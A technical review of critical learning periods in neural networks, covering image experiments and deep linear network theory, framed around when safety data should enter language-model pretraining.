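# Critical learning periods in neural networks and when safety data should enter training

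## Training stages, plasticity and what a critical period would mean

In neural networks, a critical period is a stretch of training in which the data has effects that later training does not undo. The term comes from biology, and the best-studied case is vision, where a few months of bad sight in infancy can leave an eye weak for life. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) applied the term to artificial networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, after finding that an image classifier trained too long on blurred pictures at the start never caught up with one trained on sharp pictures throughout.

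The idea of a critical period bears on when to train language models for safety. Developers want their models to refuse dangerous requests, but most train for this only at the end, when the model has already learned nearly everything it knows. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that such late training is brittle, since further training on harmless material can erode its effects. One possible remedy is to introduce safety data much earlier. Safety data is text that developers add to the training corpus, or rewrite within it, to make the model behave more safely. Whether earlier is better depends on how early data affects a network, and a critical period is only one possibility.

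### Gradient steps and the learning rate

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the real text. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it always gives it one tenth.

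Training starts from random weights and repeats one small operation. It takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps, $J$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training on a text changes the weights, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order of the data can matter. The formula has no term for how long the network has trained. If a network becomes harder to change as it trains, the cause must be either the current values of its weights or the way the developer sets $\eta$.

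Developers nearly always begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate $\eta$ climbs from near zero to its peak, and then follow a schedule. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes one common schedule, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it to zero. A cosine schedule instead lowers the rate along half a cosine wave as soon as the warm-up ends. If it ends at zero, the rate is 35 percent of its peak after 60 percent of the run and about 2 percent after 90 percent. Text seen late in such a schedule therefore moves the weights far less than the same text would early on, regardless of the network's state.

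### The stages of a language model's training

Pretraining comes first and makes up most of training. In this stage, the model predicts the next token over a huge and varied corpus. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, selected mixture, typically richer in code, mathematics and instruction-style text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

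The Allen Institute for AI published every training stage of its Olmo 3 family of models, so the relative size of each stage is known. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 to 100 billion of long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, including a day and a half of midtraining, and post-training took about nine days. The stages overlap in content, since the Olmo team deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the models for later stages. Midtraining also has no standard length. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) found that it ranged from 2 to 20 percent of total training in published models.

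The number of passes over the training data matters when applying results from image networks to language models. An image classifier typically goes through the same pictures dozens of times, and each pass is called an epoch. Language models usually make a single pass over their corpus, as *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes, so the order of the data determines the only point at which the model sees each text. A language model may therefore never see its early data again, whereas an image network returns to the same pictures in later epochs.

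### The biological model

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of young kittens closed for the first three months of life. When they reopened it, the eye was blind because most cells in the visual cortex now responded only to the other eye. Adult cats showed no such change. In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981), Wiesel explains that they called the window in which the system could still change in this way the "critical period". It lasts three to four months in cats. In macaque monkeys, sensitivity is greatest in the first six weeks and gone by about two years. One monkey had an eye closed from day 21 to day 30 and then lived for four years with both eyes open, but its sight in that eye only partly recovered.

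The same pattern holds in people. Adults who have had cataracts for many years see normally after surgery, while children born with a cataract often do not. *Human deprivation amblyopia* (Duffy, Bear and colleagues, 2023) reviews cases of infants born with a cataract in one eye. Outcomes were far worse when treatment began after about four months of age, and in the worst cases the eye could see only the movement of a hand.

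Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, call a period "critical" only if its effects become fixed when it ends. They call it "sensitive" if experience has a strong influence but the result can still change. Permanence is hard to establish because an effect that survives one treatment may be reversed by another. In *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021) used a nerve toxin to briefly silence the good eye in animals past the age at which ordinary treatment works. The weak eye recovered fully, and the recovery lasted. In mice, closing the good eye for a week instead produced a gain that faded. A claim that later training does not undo an effect in a network should therefore specify which later training was tried and how much.

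The analogy is weak in one obvious way, since brains change chemically as they age and the gradient rule does not. *Lost but not erased* (2026) uses this difference to argue that the order of experience can produce lasting effects without a biological clock. Plasticity stayed fixed in the speech models it studied, yet early exposure to a language left traces that lasted after the exposure stopped. The paper proposes order as the default explanation, so a claim about maturation would have to explain the effects better.

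### Four effects that look alike

Suppose A is a large body of text in British spelling and B is an equally large one in American spelling. One network trains on A and then on B. Another trains only on B, for as many steps as the first network trains on B. The table gives invented losses for four pure cases, measured on text that neither network has seen.

| | Loss on B after phase B | Loss on B after ten times as much B | Loss on A, before and after phase B | Spelling in free writing |
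|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 2.5 | 2.4 | – | American |
| A then B, critical period | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5, then 2.5 | mixed |
| A then B, loss of plasticity | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.5, then 2.5 | mixed |
| A then B, forgetting | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5, then 3.1 | American |
| A then B, extra weight on recent data | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5, then 2.5 | American |

In the critical-period case the gap on B stays open however long phase B goes on. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, define a quantity for exactly this. They train one model on other data first and one on the target data first, give both the same second phase, and take the difference in target loss in the limit of endless training:

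$$\Delta_{\text{prim}} = \lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ \ell(\theta_{\text{other first}}(t)) - \ell(\theta_{\text{target first}}(t)) \right]$$

The underlying handicap is called primacy bias. Researchers cannot train forever, so in practice they stop when the target score has levelled off, and calling a gap "permanent" is always an extrapolation from there. Establishing a critical period takes more than a lasting gap; it also requires a run in which A comes in the middle of B rather than at the start. If A does no lasting harm in that run, its early position caused the gap. The lasting effect can also be beneficial. Early safety data that left a good habit which no later training removed would also meet the definition, and that possibility is the argument for starting early.

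Loss of plasticity looks identical to a critical period if one reads only the first column. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines loss of plasticity as a decline in how much a model improves on a target under a fixed training budget. Its test takes a copy of the network at intervals, trains it on Vietnamese (a language absent from the main training) and adds up the loss along the way, so slow learning counts against the network even if its final performance is good. The test did show a decline in small language models. One difference from a critical period is that, in the pure case, more training on B closes the gap. The cause also differs, since plasticity declines with the length of training, whereas a critical period depends on what the data contained at one particular time.

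Forgetting is measured by comparing the first network's performance on A before and after phase B. The comparison with B alone gives almost no information about it. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting this way in their own setting, as the rise in loss on the pretraining data. A network that changes easily learns B quickly but may lose A as quickly, a tension that researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma.

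Extra weight on recent data is the effect easiest to mistake for forgetting, because in both cases the network writes "color". If the network still predicts "colour" in a plainly British passage, it has not forgotten the British spelling, and training on B has only set its default. To check that the order caused this, researchers can train another network on B and then A and see whether the default flips. A real experiment will usually contain several of these effects at once, so a single score at the end of training rarely distinguishes them.

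### Three questions about safety data

For safety data the problem splits into three questions, and studies that answer one of them are easily read as answering another.

1. Does early exposure change the final model at all?
2. Does the change survive later training?
3. Does the same data do less when it comes later?

Comparing two base models, one trained with early safety data and one without, answers the first question. Answering the second requires putting both models through the same later training. Sam and colleagues test their models as base models, after instruction tuning, and again after benign fine-tuning, which here means training on school mathematics unrelated to safety. If forgetting dominates, the benefit of early safety data disappears at some point during the later training.

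The schedule depends on the third question. Even if the answer to the first two is yes, late data might work and last as well as early data. In that case a developer would do better to wait, since redoing a day and a half of midtraining takes much less time than redoing six weeks of pretraining. Late data should do less than early data if there is a critical period early in training, but more if the model gives extra weight to recent data. Sam and colleagues describe plausible fears that safety training may stay superficial if it comes too late, and may get in the way if it comes before the model has learned basic language.

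### Why timing is hard to isolate

The obvious experiment is to introduce the same safety data at different points in training and compare the results. This is difficult because at least three other factors tend to change with the starting point.

First, changing when data enters training can also change how much of it the model gets. Sam and colleagues introduced their safety data after 0, 20 or 60 percent of a 600-billion-token run. The latest start left only 240 billion tokens of training that could include safety data, and they acknowledge that the amount of safety text varied as a result. Similarly, in Harwani and Zheng's language-model runs, the model that starts on English trains on it in both halves, so it gets more English as well as getting it earlier, although they judge each half largely sufficient for convergence. Achille and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every network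 the same 160 epochs of sharp images after the blur ended, but networks with a longer blur then trained for longer overall. When training starts with a phase of other data, an experiment can match either the total length of training or the amount of good data, but not both.

Using a higher concentration of data may not make up for introducing it late. Liu and colleagues added computer code starting anywhere from 12 to 105 billion tokens into a run of 128 billion, and varied its share of the mixture from 10 to 80 percent. A high share worked best early and did harm late, which they take as a sign that the model had become less malleable. But they used a cosine learning-rate schedule. If the schedule fell to zero, the learning rate was at about 98 percent of its peak at the earliest start and 8 percent at the latest. A learning rate that low would easily explain why a high share of code achieves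 little when added late, but it is less clear why it would do worse than a low share.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on an experiment that raised the share of curated data over the last tenth of training under two schedules. With WSD, where that tenth begins at the full learning rate, the model got the best score of the four configurations. With cosine, the same change left the model slightly worse than no change. The report conjectures that a model needs time to adjust to a shift in its data, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. The slight difference is weak evidence, but only the schedule differed between the two cases. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) describes a related result at 1.5 billion parameters, in which the advantage of an ordered curriculum over random order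 held at a constant learning rate and shrank under standard decay. Developers also deliberately align learning-rate changes with changes of training stage, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) lists the ability to do this as a merit of WSD. Decay cannot be the full explanation, though, because Achille and colleagues also saw lasting damage at a constant learning rate.

The optimizer, the program that carries out the training steps, can also affect the results, though less obviously than the learning rate. Most optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and those averages still reflect the old data when new data arrives. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that studies of data order rarely separate the effect of these averages from that of the weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer at every change of language, so the decline they measured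 must come from the weights. Harwani and Zheng carried the optimizer's state over when the data changed.

The timing of safety data also affects how much training follows it. Safety data at the start of pretraining is followed by trillions of tokens before anyone tests the model, while data from midtraining may be followed only by post-training. Even choices unrelated to safety can look different after post-training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had never decayed during pretraining. A developer who tested only the base model could not see this advantage.

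## Image experiments in which early data leaves a permanent mark

The best evidence that early data can permanently affect a network comes from small image classifiers. They train quickly enough for researchers to repeat training many times, varying only the start or end of a deficit, which is a temporary degradation of the training data.

### Blurred pictures at the start of training

Achille and colleagues designed their main experiment to imitate a cataract. They used All-CNN, a convolutional classifier, which slides small learned filters across a picture to detect patterns such as edges. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, each photograph 32 by 32 pixels. To blur a picture, they shrank it to 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the original number, and enlarged it again. This removes fine texture but preserves large shapes and colours.

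Each network started from random weights and trained on blurred pictures for $t_0$ epochs, then on sharp pictures for 160 epochs. The control trained only on sharp pictures ($t_0 = 0$). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy dropped severely, and the worst networks made about three times as many errors as the control. A normally trained network also improves fastest during those first 40 to 60 epochs.

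In the control network, many first-layer filters picked out fine detail. In a network that switched from blurred to sharp pictures too late, the filters were still smooth after 160 epochs of sharp pictures, which suggests that the damaged networks lacked filters for fine detail.

The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, whose shortcut connections help the gradient reach the lower layers, and in a network without convolutions that learned to read handwritten digits. Changing the optimizer made little difference. The effect was stronger in deeper networks, so making a network larger does not obviously protect it. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and found the same pattern, with accuracies about one percentage point lower. It also compared each damaged network with one that had trained on sharp pictures for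 the same total number of epochs, so the gap does not come from the longer training.

The weak point of the design is the learning rate. It started at 0.05 and fell by 3 percent every epoch, so it was at 16 percent of its initial value after 60 epochs and 5 percent after 100. Every network got 160 sharp epochs, but networks that started them later trained on them at lower learning rates. For a network with 60 blurred epochs, the learning rates over the sharp phase add up to only 16 percent of the control's total. Achille and colleagues write that no amount of additional training overcomes the damage. The schedule itself makes that nearly true, because even training the control forever would add less than 1 percent to its total learning rate.

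Achille and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the experiment at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. The critical period persisted and became longer. But 0.001 is a low rate, which the ordinary schedule reaches only after about 128 epochs. Achille and colleagues found that their networks converged at this rate. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, used the same fixed rate in a related experiment, got almost twice the usual test error and called the result inconclusive. A network that has not converged may only be learning slowly, which would indicate loss of plasticity rather than a critical period. The fixed-rate runs also don't show whether a high rate could repair the damage, and Pawlak closed most of the gap by resetting the rate when the blur ended.

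### Moving the blur through training

In the main experiment, every blur started at epoch 0, so longer blurs also ended later, and the effect of length could not be separated from the effect of timing. Achille and colleagues therefore fixed the blur's length at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The blur did the most lasting harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late. Earlier experiments on kittens, with one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages, produced a similarly shaped curve.

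Testing for a critical period requires this comparison, but the falling learning rate could produce a similar curve. By epoch 100 the learning rate is a twentieth of its initial value, so blur at that point can do little damage. Blur at the very start can do a lot, but the learning rate is still high when the blur is removed, which helps the network recover. We would expect that trade-off alone to produce a peak somewhere in between.

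### Why blur does more harm than noise

Achille and colleagues also tried early data that was wrong in other ways, each time later switching the network to normal pictures and labels.

| Early training data | What was wrong with it | Result after normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | No fine detail | Large lasting loss |
| Upside-down pictures | Orientation only | Quick return to the control's accuracy |
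| Swapped class labels | Names of the classes only | Quick return to the control's accuracy |
| Random noise in place of pictures | No information about real pictures | Lasting loss, but much milder than with blur |

An upside-down photograph still has edges and textures, so most of what a network learns from it stays useful. Swapped labels can be corrected in the last layer. Networks recovered from both, which rules out the simplest explanation of the blur result, that any long stretch of wrong data uses up a network's ability to change. The blur result is also hard to explain by learning rate alone, because these networks recovered under the same kind of schedule. A low rate was apparently enough to rename the classes, but not to build filters that earlier training had never required.

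The most surprising result is that a network trained first on noise recovered better than one trained first on blurred photographs, even though memorising an arbitrary label for each noise pattern taught it nothing about photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that blurred images convey some information, from which the network wrongly learns that pictures have no fine structure. They compare training on noise to rearing animals in the dark, which can prolong the critical period and do less harm than distorted vision.

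Pawlak's results for a wider set of corruptions broadly fit this account. At moderate strength, changes in brightness or colour saturation left no measurable gap. Fog, snow and several kinds of blur left gaps of less than two percentage points, while coarse pixels, heavy JPEG compression and frosted-glass distortion left larger ones. Pawlak also compared three types, including noise and blur, at several strengths. Noise did the most harm of the three at moderate strength and the least at high strength, where little of the picture was left to mislead the network.

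If text models behaved like these image networks, the parts of safety training most likely to need an early start would be those that depend on basic features a model cannot easily build later. Deciding which requests to refuse looks more like relabelling, which the image networks learned late without trouble. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a critical period for one kind of data need not extend to another.

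A lasting mark can also be useful. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, call the critical-period account incomplete because it considers only accuracy on clean pictures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, starting with strongly blurred pictures and reducing the blur in steps over the first 40. The resulting networks were slightly worse on clean test pictures, but their average error on corrupted ones was up to 8.3 percent lower.

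The early blur probably does not account for all of this gain. When Raj and colleagues switched entirely to sharp pictures, the networks quickly got worse at recognising blurred ones, which is ordinary forgetting. They therefore kept mixing earlier blur levels into later training, and by their formula a fifth of the pictures in the last 160 epochs were still blurred. Because the gain comes from early blur together with continued training on blurred pictures, it is weak evidence that an early benefit lasts on its own.

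### Networks that must combine two sources

A network can be permanently changed without losing accuracy, because it may find another way to do the task. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, looked for such changes in a ResNet-18 with two separate pathways that merge partway through. One pathway received the left half of each CIFAR-10 picture and the other received the right half. In one experiment, they blurred only the right half at first. In another, both halves were sharp but came from different pictures for the first epochs, and the network had to classify one of the two, chosen at random. They then trained each network normally for 180 epochs.

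The researchers wanted to know which half each unit in the last internal layer depended on. They held the right half fixed, tried many left halves and measured the variance of the unit's output, $V_L$. Doing the same with the halves exchanged gave $V_R$. The relative source variance combines the two:

$$\text{RSV} = \frac{V_L - V_R}{V_L + V_R}$$

It is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right half, and 0 for one that depends equally on both.

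After ordinary training, most units were near 0. After a long enough blur on the right, the units responded almost only to the left half, even after 180 epochs with both halves sharp. When the halves were mismatched, some units responded to the left and others to the right, but hardly any responded to both. Kleinman and colleagues compare this to animals with a squint, whose brain cells come to respond to one eye or the other. Final accuracy fell much less than these changes would suggest, because half a picture is often enough to recognise an object such as a ship. The pattern also appeared at a fixed learning rate of 0.0005, although that rate is also low.

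Another experiment used a video task in which one source is not enough. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had to recognise an action from two frames of a clip, so it had to use the motion between them. For 20 of its 120 training epochs, the two frames came from unrelated clips. When those 20 epochs fell in the sensitive early part of training, final accuracy dropped by up to 20 percent.

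Early mismatches had far less effect when Kleinman and colleagues changed the training task. They hid most of both frames and trained the transformer to reconstruct the missing patches, so that it could use one frame to fill in the other. They then briefly fine-tuned it on action labels. They suspect that sources compete when the network is trained only to predict the right label, and that reconstruction makes it learn how they relate.

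This may be the most relevant result of the early image work for language models, since predicting the next token is closer to filling in a missing patch than to classification. However, other differences confound the comparison. The reconstruction runs lasted 800 epochs instead of 120, and they ended with 20 epochs of fine-tuning on matched frames at a newly raised learning rate, which alone might have repaired some of the damage. Kleinman and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the units' preferences only slightly, but they checked this in a network that had never had a deficit.

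### Regularisation that works only early

Golatkar and colleagues extended the idea from harmful data to helpful training methods. They studied regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Their two methods were weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero, and data augmentation, which here meant random crops and mirror images of the training pictures. They switched each method on or off at different points in 200-epoch runs, adding some epochs when the switch came very late.

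Stopping either method after about epoch 100 did not measurably reduce accuracy, but starting late did, at least for weight decay. A ResNet-18 trained with weight decay throughout had a test error of about 5 percent on CIFAR-10. Starting weight decay 50 epochs late raised the error to 7 percent, even though weight decay then stayed on until the end. When applied for only 50 epochs, weight decay improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points if it started at epoch 0, by 1.39 points if it started at epoch 25, and by 0.24 points if it started at epoch 50.

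Changing weight decay late in training still noticeably shifted the overall size of the weights, but it hardly affected accuracy. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early regularisation steers a network into a region with many equally good solutions, so it matters little where in the region the network ends up. The result also held when the learning rate stayed constant for 60 epochs at a time and then fell to a tenth of its value, but that schedule also starts with a high rate and ends with a low one.

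Early weight decay is the clearest case of a lasting early benefit, but it is a rule for updating weights, not a kind of data. Data augmentation does change the data, and its timing mattered much less. Fifty epochs of augmentation helped about equally wherever they came in training. Timing mattered more in networks without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between layers), where augmentation helped most in the middle epochs. The strong timing effect was found with weight decay, which limits how far this work supports introducing safety data early.

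### Attempts to find the exact epochs

By 2025 the idea had a practical use. If expensive training methods help only early, developers can save money by stopping them at the right moment. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) tried to find that moment for data augmentation. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of every picture per epoch, then cut this to one copy. They tried every epoch as the cut-off, which gave 200 trained networks, and used saved checkpoints to avoid repeating the early epochs each time.

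Accuracy was already close to its full value when the three copies were used only until epoch 24. Extending the augmentation improved accuracy further only when it lasted until about epoch 60 or later, and the difference was small. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 until epoch 100, so a falling rate cannot explain why the benefit levelled off so early. The exact epoch is uncertain, however, because using three copies instead of one raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. A later cut-off also gave the network more training steps, so some of the early gain may come from extra training.

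To find this epoch during a single run, Fukase and colleagues treated all the weights as one long vector and used cosine distance to measure how far its direction had moved from its random starting direction. This distance grows quickly at first and then more slowly. They placed the end of the critical period where the slope over five epochs, on a rescaled graph, drops below 45 degrees. In the run where they already knew when the period ended, the rule gave epoch 24.

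It did less well in other tests. With a ResNet-50, stopping at the detected point saved about half the training time on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy fell by 0.32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by 2.36 on CIFAR-100, so the extra copies were probably still useful on CIFAR-100 after the critical period had supposedly ended.

Another of their experiments suggests that late data can still help. After the critical period, they trained on only 1 percent of the data per epoch. Returning to the full augmented data for the last of 200 epochs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 on CIFAR-100. They use "critical period" to mean the time during which a method still adds something, which is a looser sense than a period in which damage occurs that later training cannot undo.

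In *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) placed the decisive window even earlier, within the first 20 of 500 epochs. They trained with Mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels, and switched it off only at the start. This improved accuracy by a few tenths of a point in most networks and by 1.4 points in a small vision transformer. Switching it off later in training, also for 20 epochs, had almost no effect.

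The boundary is doubtful, however. In one network, starting with 20 epochs without Mixup gave a gain of 0.3 points, 25 epochs a loss of 3 points and 45 epochs a loss of only 0.7. A window that closes would not produce that pattern. The paper notes that gradients can explode when Mixup starts abruptly, so a few failed runs could account for the numbers. The result also fits poorly with Golatkar and colleagues' work, since here less augmentation at the start helps. Early epochs may well be unusually sensitive, but which data belongs in them remains an open question.

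### Faces with only the eyes or the mouth in focus

In *A critical period for developing face recognition*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to 37,000 photographs of 50 people. They trained a ResNet-50 on versions of the photographs with only the eyes or only the mouth sharp, then switched to fully sharp faces either during or after the critical period. They treated the first 30 of 150 epochs as the critical period because the network learned fastest then.

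A network that saw full faces from the start recognised 87.3 percent of test pictures. One that first saw faces with only the mouth sharp, then switched to full faces at epoch 15, reached 84.7 percent, and one that started with only the eyes sharp reached 85.7 percent. Switching at epoch 80 brought no improvement. The late switch left only 70 epochs for full faces, compared with 135 after the early one, but the learning rate mattered more. It halved whenever progress stalled, and by epoch 80 it had fallen from 0.01 to below 0.001. When Wang and colleagues restored the original rate at that point, the network began to learn from full faces again. They concluded that the learning rate determines the critical period.

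The study also switched networks from images with sharp eyes to images with sharp mouths. After a switch at epoch 15, the network relied mainly on the mouth and performed much like one trained on mouths from the beginning. The later training mostly overwrote what it had learned about eyes. The window in this study therefore resembles a period of high plasticity more than a strict critical period, and introducing safety data early would have little benefit unless the same data continued.

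### Small networks and repeated pictures

Going by its published layer sizes, All-CNN has about 1.6 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as even a small language model. In a run with 60 blurred epochs, the network trained on each of the 50,000 pictures 60 times blurred and then 160 times sharp, always with the same label.

This repetition makes the lasting damage more striking, since the network had 160 chances to correct what it had learned from each blurred picture. But it may also help cause the damage. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on badly blurred pictures has to memorise labels case by case, which is possible only because the same pictures are repeated. The gradients reaching the first layers were no smaller after a blur than without one, so the damage does not seem to occur because memorised answers leave no error to learn from. Language-model training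 usually makes a single pass over fresh data, which none of these experiments did.

The length of the deficit also matters. Blur caused severe damage only when it lasted for 40 to 60 epochs, followed by 160 epochs of sharp images, so blur took up between a fifth and just over a quarter of the run. This proportion may not carry over to language models. If it did, the equivalent deficit in Olmo 3's pretraining would last for more than a trillion tokens, and every text in that stretch would need to have the same flaw.

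## Why early data could leave a permanent mark

The image experiments show that early data can have lasting effects, but they don't explain how. Some researchers have looked for the mechanism in Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a network's outputs depend on its weights. Others have studied networks simple enough to write down equations for their learning, and used those equations to see which terms make an early difference last.

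### Fisher information

If a small change to a weight barely alters a network's predictions, the network makes little use of that weight. The Fisher information matrix measures this sensitivity for every weight and every pair of weights. The full matrix is too large to compute, so Achille and colleagues used its trace, which adds up the sensitivities to the individual weights:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)} \left[ \left\| \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \right\|^2 \right]$$

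To estimate it, they drew a random label $y$ for each picture $x$ from the network's own probabilities $p_w(y|x)$. They then computed the gradient of $\log p_w(y|x)$ with respect to the weights, squared its length and averaged the result over many pictures.

In a ResNet trained on sharp pictures, the trace of the Fisher information rose steeply in the early epochs, then fell once accuracy began to improve more slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as a phase in which the network discards detail it does not need. But part of the fall may occur simply because predictions become more confident. For example, a network with a single weight can give one of two classes a probability $p$ through the logistic function. Its Fisher information is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

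The trace also tracked the sensitive window. Achille and colleagues compared it with the harm done by a fixed-length blur starting at different epochs, and the two curves had nearly the same shape. They matched the curves with a formula that has three adjustable constants, which can stretch and bend a curve but cannot move its peak. The comparison therefore firmly supports only the finding that both curves peak at about the same time. Even this depends on dating each blur by its first epoch, since a 40-epoch blur that starts at the peak lies entirely after it.

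A deficit changed how sensitivity was distributed across the layers. Without one, All-CNN depended mostly on its middle layers (the third to fifth), which handle patterns of intermediate size. After 100 epochs of blur, it depended more on layers six and seven, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the pictures became sharp. If the blur ended earlier, the sixth layer quickly lost importance and the middle layers partly recovered. Upside-down pictures, which do no lasting harm, left the distribution unchanged. Noise shifted sensitivity towards the lower layers, which may explain why networks recover from noise more easily than from blur.

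### Why the match does not establish a cause

All of this evidence is correlational. Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss, so Achille and colleagues suggest that a network passes through a narrow, steep-sided region early in training and then settles in a wide valley that it cannot leave if the data changes. But they warn that the curvature at the end of training may be a by-product of good generalisation rather than its cause. Pawlak repaired almost all of the blur damage with the learning rate restored, which suggests that a network can leave such a valley if its steps are large enough.

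A bigger difficulty is that a high trace does not consistently go with poor accuracy. It did in the blur experiment, where blur raised the trace and it stayed high after the blur ended. Golatkar and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the timing of weight decay. Networks whose trace peaked higher during training had better final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92, while the final value of the trace had no significant correlation with accuracy. They suggest that too much and too little curvature may both be harmful, which could reconcile the results but makes the trace a poor guide to damage.

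Testing for a cause requires changing the trace directly. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) did this in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* by adding a penalty on the trace to the loss. One image classifier scored 45.9 percent on CIFAR-100 at its best learning rate and 36.9 percent at a much lower rate, where the trace rose sharply early in training. With the penalty, the low-rate network scored 49.9 percent. Networks ended up clearly worse when the penalty started later. This is good evidence that early curvature affects the final network. When Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with random ones, the penalty reduced how much the networks memorised the random labels. But they did not test an early image deficit such as blur, so we still don't know whether holding the trace down while the images are blurred would prevent the damage.

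### How a feature grows in a deep linear network

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. A single layer could compute the same functions, but depth changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that, under simple starting conditions, the task splits into separate features, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. The data determines each feature's target strength, $s$, and the feature's current strength in the network, $a$, starts near zero.

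Suppose a network has $D$ layers, each of which multiplies the feature by the same weight $w$. Its strength is then $a = w^D$, and the squared-error loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$. The gradient rule changes the weight in each layer in proportion to the remaining error and to the product of the weights in all the other layers:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{D-1}(s-a)$$

When every layer changes at this rate, the strength grows by $D w^{D-1}$ times as much:

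$$\frac{da}{dt} = D\,w^{D-1} \cdot w^{D-1}(s-a) = D\,a^{2-\frac{2}{D}}\,(s-a)$$

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) bases its account on this equation, apart from a constant that sets the unit of time. With one layer, the exponent is 0 and growth depends only on the remaining error. With two layers, it is 1, so growth is proportional to current strength. With three layers, it is 4/3, and in very deep networks it approaches 2. In networks with more than one layer, growth depends on current strength because the learning signal for each layer passes through all the others and almost vanishes while their weights are near zero.

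A feature therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the error approaches zero. Saxe and colleagues showed that in the two-layer case, this takes time roughly inversely proportional to the target strength, so the network learns the strongest features first. They also showed that the difference between the squared weights of the two layers never changes, so if the weights start equal, they remain equal to each other throughout training.

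### Two pathways competing for the same feature

To study competition, Kleinman and colleagues used a network with two parallel pathways whose outputs add up. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, had introduced this model. If a feature has strength $a$ in one pathway and $b$ in the other, both pathways learn from the same remaining error:

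$$\frac{da}{dt} = D\,a^{2-\frac{2}{D}}(s-a-b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = D\,b^{2-\frac{2}{D}}(s-a-b)$$

Suppose both pathways start at 0.01 and the target is 1. If neither is blocked, each reaches 0.5. Suppose instead that the second pathway is blocked until the first reaches 0.9. In Kleinman and colleagues' experiments, blocking a pathway stops its weights from changing, but its output still counts toward the total. The remaining error when the block ends is therefore 1 − 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.09.

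With two layers, each pathway grows in proportion to its own strength, so their ratio stays at 90 to 1. Growth stops when the strengths add up to 1, which leaves the second pathway at 1/91, or about 0.011. With one layer, both pathways grow at the same speed whatever their strength, so they split the remaining 0.09 equally and the second ends at 0.055.

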